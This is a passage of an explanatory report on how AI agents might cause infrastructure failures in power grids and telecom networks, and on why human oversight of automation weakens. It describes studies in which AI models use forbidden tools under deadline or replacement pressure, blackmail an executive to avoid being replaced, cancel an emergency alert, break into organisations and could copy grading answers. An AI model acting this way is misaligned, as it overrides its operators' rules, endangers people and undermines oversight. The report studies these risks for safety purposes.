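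Operators can also redesign a system so that faults spread less easily. Microsoft plans to divide its gateways into smaller failure zones and to change how Teams traffic moves after a fault, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). If the servers were split into ten equal, fully separate zones, a cascade in one would reach a tenth of them. But each zone would need its own spare capacity because it could no longer use the others', and, as with the N-1 rule, that extra equipment would stand idle on most days.

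### Did AI cause the November outages?

Many people wondered whether AI was behind the two outages, which came a day apart. The FAA had announced the national expansion of SMART, its AI planning tool, three days before the ground stop. When reporters asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin about AI, he said "we can't rule out anything at this point" (Jalopnik, *FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop*). A stranded passenger told CityNews that she didn't necessarily believe what the government said (*Could everything be broken?*, 2026).

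FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" behind the ground stop, according to Hindustan Times' *FAA administrator Bryan Bedford says nationwide ground stop for ‘the right reasons'*. Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with cyber activity or AI agents, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026).

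Bedford's statement was weak evidence when he made it, because investigators did not yet know which equipment had failed or why. His December testimony is much stronger because it traces the flood of connection attempts to a technician, a device and a faulty line, leaving little that AI involvement would help explain. SMART also only gives advice, so it had no obvious way to send connection attempts through a telecom network. Microsoft's detailed account likewise explains the outage without an agent.

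AI could still have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner suggested that organizations were rushing to repair the many software flaws that AI tools now find, sometimes applying several updates at once. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said she suspected much the same, according to Singh in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. Neither offered evidence about a particular outage. The idea fits the FAA outage poorly, since L3Harris was replacing 25-year-old hardware, not patching a newly discovered flaw. It is more plausible for Microsoft, whose defect arrived in a software fix. But Microsoft hasn't disclosed what that fix was for or how it found the original problem, and its engineers had months to notice the mistake.

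These cases were fairly easy to attribute because nobody claimed that an agent had touched the equipment. On a network where agents and people both change settings, investigators would need records to answer several questions. The table lists these questions alongside what is known about El Dorado.

| Question | Record needed | At El Dorado |
|---|---|---|
| What changed before the failure? | Each device's settings over time, with clocks that agree across the network | L3Harris holds the logs; access is in dispute |
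| Who or what made the change? | A separate account for every person and every agent | An L3Harris technician |
| Did AI influence the person? | The recommendations the person saw and the tools that wrote the code or settings | No public sign that it did |
| Would the network have failed anyway? | A copy of the network on which to repeat the events with and without the change | No public result from such a test |

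Separate accounts for AI agents are the cheapest of these measures and the easiest to neglect. At Amazon, the coding agent Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers. If an agent also signs in under an engineer's name, the log will show that the engineer made the change, and investigators could wrongly conclude that AI wasn't involved. Accurate clocks matter most in a power grid, where investigators may need the order of events within a single second to tell which plant failed first. Even the investigators of the Iberian blackout had trouble getting complete records from all the power stations involved.

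Investigators also need access to the records. According to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*, Duffy told the Senate that he couldn't get the logs because L3Harris owned them. L3Harris replied that it had given full access and that FAA officials had been reading the logs at its headquarters since 14 November. Bedford said the FAA had been unable to interview the technician. If an agent had done the work, its developer would also hold some of the essential records and would have its own reasons to be careful about sharing them.

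If an agent had installed the settings at El Dorado, met the same difficulty and forced them through, its command log would look the same whether or not it had known about the faulty line. So investigators would also need the line measurements it had read and any warning the device had returned.

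## How could an agent cause such a failure?

The technician at El Dorado forced an installation through without knowing about a faulty fibre line. An agent that lacked the same information could make the same mistake. Agents could also cause a failure by pursuing a badly chosen target, working against one another, sharing a defect, or knowingly breaking a rule. Agents in live systems have already acted on false information, pursued a bad target and broken rules, but the known cases were in software. City-wide blackouts caused in these ways are still conjecture.

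| Path | Live systems | Simulations and laboratories | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy objective | Software agents that pursued a passing score | A network agent that saved energy by ignoring rare surges | An agent that runs a grid past its N-1 limit |
| False or stale information | Test agents wrongly told that they were offline | Agents that approved unsafe solar output because of faulty records | A regional blackout with this cause |
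| Conflicting goals | No confirmed case in telecoms | Radio programs that reversed each other's settings | A conflict that spreads across a network |
| Common cause | Ordinary software, such as Microsoft's gateways | Different models that made the same error | Agents failing at several utilities at once |
| Knowing rule-breaking | Agents in the Hugging Face break-in | Models that used forbidden tools under pressure | An agent that overrides a safety lock on live equipment |

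### A target that ignores the next failure

The city in the earlier example draws 900 MW and has three lines rated at 400 MW each. The N-1 rule caps the total flow on the lines at 800 MW, so power stations inside the city have to supply the other 100 MW. Suppose these stations cost 30 euros more per megawatt-hour than the distant ones, and an agent schedules both groups. The operator scores the agent on total cost, with a large penalty for every overloaded line. The agent shuts down the city's stations and brings in all 900 MW over the lines. Each line carries 300 MW, so there is no penalty, and the operator saves 3,000 euros an hour.

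The penalty covers only overloads that exist now, so the agent's record looks excellent until the first line trips. If each of the three lines trips twice a year, one trips about every two months (8,760 hours divided by 6 is 1,460 hours). In that time the agent saves roughly 4.4 million euros. When a line trips, the two remaining lines are 12.5 per cent above their rating, and the city loses power unless somebody reduces the flow within minutes. An eight-hour outage, at 10,000 euros for each megawatt-hour not delivered, would cost 72 million euros, about sixteen times what the agent saved.

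The prices are invented, but an experiment with network agents found a similar trade-off. *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025) compares two agents that assign bandwidth and computing capacity to network slices. One agent kept a reserve for rare surges in demand, and the other ignored them. The second agent mostly saved between 26 and 30 per cent of the energy and the first between 2 and 15 per cent. The second agent did this by running close to the point of failure, and the surges made it miss its service guarantees. An operator who compared only the energy bills would choose the wrong agent. However, the second agent was designed to ignore surges, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would neglect such risks without being designed to.

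The natural way to stop a scheduling agent from causing a failure is to check its schedules before they reach the power stations. A fixed program can simulate the loss of each line in turn and refuse any schedule that would overload another line. Grid operators already run such simulations, so the danger arises mainly if someone lets an agent's commands bypass them or lets the agent edit their inputs. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) describes a checking program called TwinGridShield that released no unsafe actions in its main tests. But when the line ratings in its data were 20 per cent too high, it accepted 30 per cent of the unsafe actions.

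### How well do agents look for trouble?

A better-designed agent would look for dangerous outages itself. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a standard model grid with 39 nodes. The grid's 46 lines and transformers make 1,035 possible pairs, and the task was to find the pairs whose loss together would do the most damage. Each agent could simulate 80 pairs and then had to report 20.

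GPT-5.5, the best of the four language models, found an average of 6 of the 20 worst pairs. A short script that simulated the pairs with the most heavily loaded lines found about 10, and choosing pairs at random found between one and two. The script's ranking was one of the six tools the agents could use, so GPT-5.5 could have matched the script by working down the list. The other three models, which ran on local computers, reported fewer than two each. One of them, Command-R, simulated some severe cases but submitted a report in only one of its eight runs. None of the four models tried to make the grid safer, although they had a tool for changing the output of power stations.

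These results are weaker evidence against AI agents than they seem. The grid was small, the simulation left out voltage, and GPT-5.5 did much better on some of the eight versions of the grid than on others. The N-1 rule also concerns single failures, of which there are only 46, so an agent could simulate them all and still have calls left.

Agents have done much better in other tests. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten possible short circuits and asked them to pick out the three most dangerous, simulate them and evaluate remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten of their runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, the smaller Haiku 4.5 in seven, and a small open model in none. In a second task, a simulated solar plant was unstable because four of its control settings were far too aggressive. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired it in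 every run, usually at the first attempt, and changed only the four settings they were allowed to change.

GPT-5.5 took both the outage test and the short-circuit test, so the model's general ability can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent ten candidates and a seven-step procedure, while Mylonas and colleagues left it to choose which of 1,035 pairs to simulate. Current agents may be good at carrying out a study that an engineer has laid out but considerably worse at working out where the danger lies. If so, an operator who has watched an agent carry out such studies well could easily trust it too much to find the dangers itself.

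In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), the strongest agents scored near the maximum on 41 kinds of compact engineering problem, such as calculating a fault current or setting a relay. Trashchenkov doesn't claim that these scores measure competence at industrial scale. He also warns that an agent can argue well for a relay setting that disconnects the wrong part of the network, and that a reader who skims the argument won't notice. The benchmark therefore ignores the agents' explanations and checks their answers by recalculating the physics.

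### Wrong or outdated information

An agent with a sensible target can still do harm if its records of the equipment are wrong. A check on its actions may not help, because the check often uses the same records. Xia tested this on a simulated neighbourhood grid with 123 nodes and 26 solar installations. The grid operator limits how much power the installations can export, since too much raises the voltage, and the agent decides whether to relax those limits. Relaxing them is unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere on the grid more than 5 per cent above normal. The simulation contains a hidden true grid and a separate model built from the operator's records, and Xia put errors into the records.

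With accurate records, a standard check approved 3 per cent of the unsafe requests. Neighbourhood grids have three separate circuits, called phases, and a house or solar installation usually connects to one of them. When the records listed one installation on the wrong phase, the check approved 42 per cent, because it calculated the voltage rise on the wrong circuit. When one line's resistance to current was 60 per cent higher than recorded, the check approved 24 per cent. When an installation's automatic voltage control was off but the records listed it as on, the check approved 12 per cent.

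Large errors were easier to catch. When the records showed a whole section of the grid connected in the wrong place, the measurements no longer fitted the model, and the check refused every request, safe or unsafe. It would have kept doing so until somebody corrected the records. An operator under pressure to restore service might be tempted to switch such a check off.

In November 2026, Xia put three of Anthropic's models in charge of the decisions and gave them access to customers' electricity meters, which provide separate voltage readings. When an installation was recorded on the wrong phase, 23 requests were unsafe. A script that trusted the records caused a violation in 13 of them, while Haiku 5.5 caused four, Sonnet 5.5 one and Opus 5.5 none. The models did not have to read the meters, but they did so in 89 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model. So a capable agent can be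 safer than simple automation when the records are wrong.

The agents were cautious even when requests were safe and the records correct, releasing only 68 to 76 per cent of the solar power they could have. Written instructions for checking the readings did not consistently help. With them, Haiku caused one violation, Sonnet four and Opus two, though these numbers are too small to show whether the instructions helped or hurt.

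Two further checks helped more, together cutting the approval rate for unsafe requests in wrong-phase cases from 42 to 12 per cent. One checks the planned action against a few customers' meters, and the other carries out a quarter or half of the change first to see whether the voltage responds as predicted. When Xia offered this stricter procedure to Haiku and Sonnet as an optional tool, they used it in at least 93 per cent of runs. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones came from requests that the procedure had wrongly approved.

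The test requests were all close to the limit, so the percentages would be lower in ordinary operation. The unsafe requests would have raised the voltage to at most 6.5 per cent above normal, which could strain equipment or make some solar installations disconnect but is far less serious than a regional blackout. Xia found that deliberately falsified measurements defeated the standard check far more often than accidental errors did.

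In an industrial plant, a level sensor might stick at 60 per cent while an agent fills a tank. The agent could notice that the level has stopped rising although the inlet is open, or it could conclude that the tank needs more liquid. In either case, a switch near the top of the tank would close the inlet, as long as the switch doesn't depend on the faulty sensor.

False information has already led agents to act on live systems. For example, Claude broke into real organizations after its instructions wrongly described it as offline. Testing the connection beforehand would have prevented this, but a better sensor would not have.

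An agent can also cause a failure by misreading accurate data. *PowerBench* (2026) tests agents on questions about power equipment. Leading models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled when they had to combine data from several. In many failed attempts, the agent had already retrieved the evidence it needed. The error can grow if the agent passes its conclusion to other agents. Al-Refai and colleagues warn that small mistakes in one agent's output can spread through a group of agents that rely on one another.

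### Agents that undo each other's changes

Agents with accurate data can still work against each other, as in the earlier example of a cell that kept switching off and on. *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (2026) describes a similar conflict between a speed agent and an energy-saving agent that both control how many blocks of radio capacity a cell uses. The speed agent asks for more blocks when the download speed falls below its target, and the energy-saving agent asks for fewer when the speed rises above its own target. The paper calls a group of agents compatible if at least one state of the network would satisfy all of them.

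Both agents can be satisfied only if the speed agent's target is no higher than the energy-saving agent's. If the speed agent's target is 20 megabits per second and the energy-saving agent's is 25, the cell can settle at any speed from 20 to 25. If the targets are swapped, no speed satisfies both. At 22, for example, the speed agent adds capacity while the energy-saving agent removes it, and neither ever has a reason to stop.

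Even compatible targets don't guarantee a stable network. Suppose the speed agent has a minimum target of 20 megabits per second and the energy-saving agent has a maximum of 25, but every change moves the speed by 8. From 19, the speed agent raises it to 27, the energy-saving agent brings it back to 19, and the cycle repeats. Smaller steps would end this, so an engineer has to check how much each agent changes the speed, as well as its target.

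Conflicts are harder to find when the agents control different settings. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts. In a direct conflict, two programs change the same setting. In an indirect conflict, they change different settings that affect the same thing. For example, antenna tilt and transmitter power both affect how far a cell reaches. An implicit conflict has no such obvious link and may show up only as a decline in performance. Wadud and colleagues simulated an energy-saving program alongside one that controls how phones move between cells.

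The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for combining radio equipment and software from different suppliers, already recognizes the problem. *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) reports that the alliance lists conflicts involving switching cells on and off, tilting antennas and steering traffic between cells. Telecom operators have begun to automate several of these jobs.

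*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) describes a laboratory test of a direct conflict, in which two programs periodically gave a network contradictory commands. One device's download speed kept rising and falling by a factor of more than two. Giving one program priority cut the variation in speed by 78 per cent without reducing the network's total throughput.

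Even simple programs can cause this kind of failure. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) uses two agents that follow fixed rules, one dividing capacity among network slices and the other capping total capacity to save energy. Neither agent can detect the other or see its goals, because the O-RAN design gives separately installed programs no channel for sharing this information. Because the rules are simple, the paper can attribute the resulting instability to the agents' interaction rather than to a flaw in either agent's reasoning. Replacing the rules with a capable language model would therefore not remove the problem unless the operator also let the agents see each other's plans.

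To prevent such conflicts, operators can test whether the agents' targets are compatible before installing them. During operation, they can make every agent submit proposals to an arbiter, a program that decides which ones to carry out. The arbiter in *Taming the Agentic RAN* puts restoring promised service first, speed second and efficiency last, and when it rejects a proposal, it sends the agent the reason. *xTRUCE* (2026) applies the idea to four agents, responsible for service quality, energy, interference and load. None of them can command the network directly, and no other goal can override the speed promised to protected users. However, a fault in the arbiter would affect every agent at once.

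The known effects are local, and it is conjecture that unstable cells could cause a national failure. One possibility is an overload in the core network. When a cell switches off, its phones move to other cells, and each move sends messages through the network. If thousands of cells switched in the same minute, for example because the same pair of agents reacted everywhere to the same evening peak, the messages could overload older equipment, as the connection attempts from El Dorado did. Making each cell wait a random time before it switches would probably prevent this.

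### One fault at many utilities

Suppose 20 utilities each use an agent, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance per year of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least five utilities have one in the same year is the sum, for every *k* from 5 to 20, of

C(20, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* utilities out of 20. The result is about 1.4 in a million.

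Now suppose that 10 per cent of the faults come from a language model that all 20 utilities share, and that each such fault strikes all of them together. Each utility's risk is still 1 per cent a year, with 0.9 per cent from its own faults and 0.1 per cent from the shared model. But because a shared fault hits all 20, the chance of five or more failures in a year rises to about 1 in 1,000, roughly 700 times higher than if all faults were independent. Even if only 1 per cent of the faults were shared, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000, or 70 times higher.

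No utility could see this difference in its own records. In both cases, the 20 utilities together would average one fault every five years, and all the faults in the first few decades would probably be isolated. A regulator who assessed each utility separately would also find the same 1 per cent everywhere. The difference matters because utilities plan on help from their neighbours after a failure, such as power, repair crews and spare parts. If the neighbours have failed too, each utility has to recover with its own resources.

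The percentages are illustrative, and the assumption that a shared fault strikes every utility is the most doubtful. Utilities would give the same model different tools, data and permissions, and many faults appear only in particular situations. But neighbouring utilities often face the same situation at the same time. A heat wave that puts one grid into conditions its agent handles badly is likely to do the same to the grids around it. A bad central update could also reach them all on the same day.

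Using models from different developers should help, but perhaps less than hoped. Xia cites earlier experiments in which independently written versions of the same program failed together more often than chance would predict. Zhang and colleagues' results include a small example with language models. Five models from three companies all underestimated the severity of one short circuit, scoring it between 0.034 and 0.045 when the true value was 0.053, probably because they estimated it from the same collection of past cases. For another short circuit, some models guessed too high and one too low, so this is only weak evidence of shared errors. Still, utilities that buy different models and feed them the same weather forecast or equipment database would have a common cause of failure.

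A shared defect can bring down a worldwide system without any agent, as happened with Microsoft's gateways. No public case exists of agents failing together at several utilities, and few utilities let agents do more than advise. Utilities could reduce the risk by adopting a new model version on different dates, so that the first to use it find its faults before the others adopt it. This works only for faults that appear quickly, and Microsoft's did not.

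### Breaking a rule to finish a task

Suppose a storm has cut off a district, and the operator tells an agent to restore power within the hour. The agent's normal command for reconnecting the line keeps failing because a repair crew has locked the line while they work on it. The agent also has a maintenance command that ignores the lock, but a written rule forbids using it without permission. If the agent uses it anyway, the line becomes live while the crew is touching it. Even a perfectly reliable agent could do this if it valued the deadline above the rule, with no faulty sensor or other agent involved.

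*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested models in situations with much the same structure. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the model a task and two tools that could complete it, one permitted and one forbidden. The instructions explain the harm the forbidden tool would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error that makes clear the model is not to blame. The model then receives up to 12 increasingly forceful messages, which stop if it uses the forbidden tool. If it gives up on the task, the next message arrives sooner. Each scenario is run with six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, financial losses and threats to replace the model, for a total of 5,874 tests.

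On average, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 per cent of tests before any pressure was applied, and in 46.9 per cent by the time pressure reached its highest level. OpenAI's o3 used it least, with its rate rising from 2.2 to 10.5 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it most, with its rate rising from 37.1 to 79.0 per cent. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the tool, they answered that they were not in more than 99 per cent of cases. Ignorance of the rule therefore doesn't explain the results, and by the test used earlier, this is misalignment in the narrow sense.

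The models relied heavily on how dangerous a tool's name sounded when deciding whether to use it. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless names but left the warnings unchanged, average use rose from 46.9 to 64.2 per cent, and use by OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. This matters for utilities because engineers tend to give commands neutral names, such as "maintenance mode" for a command that may disable a safety lock.

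These percentages may not hold in a control room. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tasks cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-copying software, but none involve running infrastructure. The permitted tool never works, so the benchmark measures what a model does when it can't finish its task legitimately, a situation that may be rare in practice. The higher figure also counts a single violation in up to 13 rounds as a failure, which gave the models many chances to fail. But the models that broke the rule did so early, on average between the second and third of the 12 pressure levels.

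Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment used more elaborate scenarios, in which 16 models from several developers controlled an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs. In another scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen would kill him, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Anthropic described this set-up as extremely contrived and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

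Both studies used invented settings, and a model may act differently when it treats a scenario as possibly fictional than when it treats the risk to people as real. Tests set in control rooms are rarer, but Xia mentions one, NRT-Bench, in which teams of language-model operators in a simulated nuclear control room lost critical safety functions under hostile testing.

Live evidence is stronger for rule-breaking than for the other paths, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face knew the attack was outside their task. They, too, were mostly stuck on problems they couldn't solve. An operator can therefore lower the risk by giving the agent an acceptable way to fail, such as letting it hand the task to an engineer without losing any of its score. In the storm example, the agent would report that the line was locked, and the district would wait.

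A written prohibition is the weakest safeguard against such an agent, because the models in both studies acted against instructions or norms they could recognize. Trashchenkov faced the same problem when designing his benchmark. An agent with access to the computer's files might find the program that grades it and copy the answers, even if told not to. He therefore removed the answers and ran each agent in an environment with no path to the grading program. A similar safeguard for the repair crew would be a lock that no command from the agent can open.

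## Why do human operators lose the ability to step in?

An agent is right to hand a locked power line over to an engineer, but the handover helps only if the engineer has the time and skill to deal with it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation tends to take both away. She was writing mainly about process plants and aircraft cockpits, but her argument doesn't depend on the kind of software used.

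Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. Operators therefore keep the hardest cases and lose the routine work that used to prepare them for those cases. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### Less practice and less time

Operators who have only watched the automation for years may lose the skill to control the process themselves. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, but one who is out of practice may overshoot, correct, and overshoot again. They may not be able to tell whether a fault or their own corrections are making the process swing. They also take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

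Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same could happen in telecom networks, where the engineers who supervise an antenna agent today have probably adjusted antennas themselves, but their successors may never do so.

Operators' skill is of limited use if they don't know the plant's current state. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. The Iberian grid collapsed too fast for an operator to take over in time. For failures that fast, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

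Automation can also hide a slow failure until little time is left to respond. Suppose a tank springs a leak that grows over several hours. The controller opens the inlet a little further each time the level drops, so the operator's screen shows a steady 60 per cent. Once the inlet is fully open, the controller can't compensate any further, the level falls and an alarm sounds. The operator may then have only a few minutes to deal with a large leak. A person filling the tank by hand would have noticed hours earlier that it needed more and more liquid.

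### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

Bainbridge cites research showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms to alert the operator to a problem, but this fails if there are too many alarms.

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A lightning storm had disturbed the refinery that morning, and for about five hours the operators tried to keep it running. A valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid flowed into a vessel and could not get out. The liquid eventually overflowed into the flare system, where a pipe broke. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

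*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the investigation report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists among the failings too many alarms, screens that gave no overview of the process, and an attempt to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. Comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it could have revealed the blockage, but operators don't have time to do that while acknowledging an alarm every few seconds.

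AI agents could help operators by grouping hundreds of alarms under one probable cause. But if the grouping is wrong, operators may be worse off than with the raw list, because they will start by looking in the wrong place.

### The alarms that never came

On 14 August 2003, an alarm failure contributed to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's report, *August 14th Blackout*. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working, and for almost an hour and a half its operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. The table follows the report's timeline.

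| Time | Event | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Nobody recognizes the failure |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, phones about a line that briefly tripped | Operators find no alarm and don't pursue it |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one | IT staff get an automatic page but don't tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and trips | Operators don't notice |
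| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server | They think they have fixed it, but the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:19 | AEP phones again, with confirmation from its own equipment | An operator replies that there are no alarms, so he sees no problem |
| 15:32 | A second major line trips | Operators don't notice |
| 15:41 | A third major line trips | A minute later, an operator tells IT staff that something is "seriously sick" |

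The backup server failed because the alarm program was already stalled when the server took it over. As with Microsoft's gateways, the backup had the same fault as the machine it replaced. Bainbridge had asked twenty years earlier who would notice when an alarm system wasn't working properly.

Psychologists call the operators' mistake automation bias, the tendency to rely on what an automated system reports, or fails to report, instead of seeking other evidence. Although the alarms had failed, FirstEnergy's control system was still collecting mostly accurate measurements. Besides the calls from AEP, the operators got three from a nuclear plant about disturbances. When the calls became hard to dismiss, one operator concluded that it had to be "somebody else's problem".

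FirstEnergy's operators had no wall map of the grid, and some screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59. The company had also given them no simulator training for emergencies. It would therefore be unfair to blame careless individuals. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organizations, including the failure to trim trees, and rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed".

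The operators also had much more time than those in Spain. About an hour passed between the loss of the first line and the loss of the one that set off the wider cascade. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. That would have meant cutting off customers, which an operator is unlikely to do unless sure there is an emergency.

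### Approving 4,000 changes a day

A company could avoid emergency handovers by having engineers approve every change before an agent makes it. Suppose a telecom company's agents propose 4,000 changes a day and each takes five minutes to review. That comes to about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts, every day. Including weekends, the company would need nearly 60 full-time reviewers. A company that bought agents to save labour is more likely to assign two people, who would have about 14 seconds for each change.

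Even 42 reviewers would have trouble staying alert. If one proposal in a thousand is dangerous, the 4,000 proposals made each day include four dangerous ones, and each reviewer sees one about every ten shifts. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and might not learn of the mistakes because a bad setting can go months without causing visible harm.

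More approval requests can make a network less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who reads five requests carefully with one who has reached the three-hundredth routine request and keeps clicking "approve". Suppose a network has 4,000 changes a day, four of them dangerous, and tired reviewers who see them all catch two of the four. If a filter picked out the 200 riskiest changes, including three of the dangerous ones, two rested reviewers could check them in a combined 17 hours or so. If they caught 90 per cent of the dangerous changes they saw, they would stop an average of 2.7 a day while reviewing a twentieth as many changes. These catch rates are invented, and the result would reverse if the filter missed most of the dangerous changes.

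### Experiments with people supervising agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 people supervised a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed the automatic checks, or code that passed them despite a silent defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the fault or misread evidence of it.

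In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, people said they checked the system's work less after it had repeatedly done well. One said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it", and a graduate student said that their coding skills were "getting rusty".

These were small studies of programming and everyday AI use, and trained grid operators may do better. But FirstEnergy's operators, who were all certified, made a similar mistake. The automatic checks there also missed a fault, and the operators took the lack of a warning as evidence that things were working.

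Experience may change how people supervise AI agents, not just make them less careful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users of its agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agents more often. This is consistent with users concentrating on exceptions instead of checking every step. The finding doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments, and they can interrupt only if something looks wrong before the action is complete.

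### Can operators check less and catch more?

The best reply to the approval problem is that engineers could check a random sample of the 4,000 changes, handle the exceptions and use displays that make errors easier to spot, instead of reviewing every change. This is probably good enough for small changes that are easy to reverse, such as a slight antenna tilt, and it's roughly how managers supervise people.

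Sampling works best for errors that recur. If engineers check a random 200 of the 4,000 changes each day, each change has a 5 per cent chance of being checked. With four dangerous changes a day, they will find one about every five days, and can then look for others like it. But 95 per cent of the dangerous changes go through unchecked. That may be acceptable if a bad change only slows downloads slightly, but not if it could wreck a transformer.

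Operators who handle only exceptional cases depend on whatever selects those cases. A filter can pick out large changes, unusual commands and equipment with a history of trouble, but it is much worse at finding a dangerous change that looks routine, such as one based on a wrong entry in the equipment records. A second AI system might do better, but someone would still have to know when to doubt it.

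Better displays have had mixed results. In one of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. In a control room, extra confidence without extra accuracy could be harmful. Bainbridge warned that a display that is ideal for normal conditions may hide the start of abnormal ones. Hollnagel and Dekker extend her argument in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024). They think the usual remedies, including training and procedures, can also make the original problem worse.

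A company can at least measure whether its reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers miss. It also treats it as a warning sign if reviews don't take longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. In the example with 42 reviewers, planting an error in one proposal in a hundred would give each reviewer about one to find per shift instead of one every ten shifts. The company would have to block any planted errors that the reviewers approved. Bainbridge objected to artificially raising the rate of computer failures because operators would stop trusting the system, so it would be wise to tell reviewers about the tests.

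### Agents that work with people

*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) draws on a study by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In these cases, automation sometimes counteracted the crew's attempts to recover, or compensated for another system's fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state. Too many alerts hid the important ones, and automation sometimes handed over control late and abruptly. Woods argues that engineers must design agents for joint work with people, especially when something disrupts the plan, and that better review isn't enough.

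The 18 cases can't show how often automation prevents accidents, because the study only covered flights where something went wrong. In those cases, crews played a central part in resolving the trouble by reconfiguring the automation. But airline pilots practise regularly in simulators, so a late handover may well be harder for control-room staff who don't.

Woods wants people to be able to see what an agent will do next, and agents to adapt before they run out of room to act. For the leaking tank, an agent could report that the inlet is 80 per cent open and still opening although the level is steady, and estimate when the inlet will reach its limit. The operator would then have perhaps an hour to step in instead of a few minutes.

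An agent can ask for help only if it recognizes that something is unusual. If it relies on a stuck sensor, for example, it has no reason to ask. Woods repeats the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which act correctly for the world in their model even when the real world is different. Woods also reports a study in which explanations from an AI system did not improve the joint performance of people and machine.

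People therefore still need to practise without the agent. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that was impractical. Since nobody can simulate unforeseen faults, she recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. Even well-practised engineers couldn't make 4,000 changes a day by hand, so the telecom company would also need fallback settings that can stay the same for days, probably with slower service and higher energy use.

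## Why does scalable oversight struggle with very complex automated systems?

Some proposals would be hard for an engineer to judge even with plenty of time and practice, because checking them takes more analysis than one person can do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the underlying problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The paper also reports an encouraging experiment, in which people who consulted an unreliable chatbot on difficult tasks did substantially better than either the chatbot or the people alone.

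Researchers have since proposed more elaborate methods, including having two AI systems debate each other, splitting a judgement into smaller ones, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels.

### Three ways to judge one request

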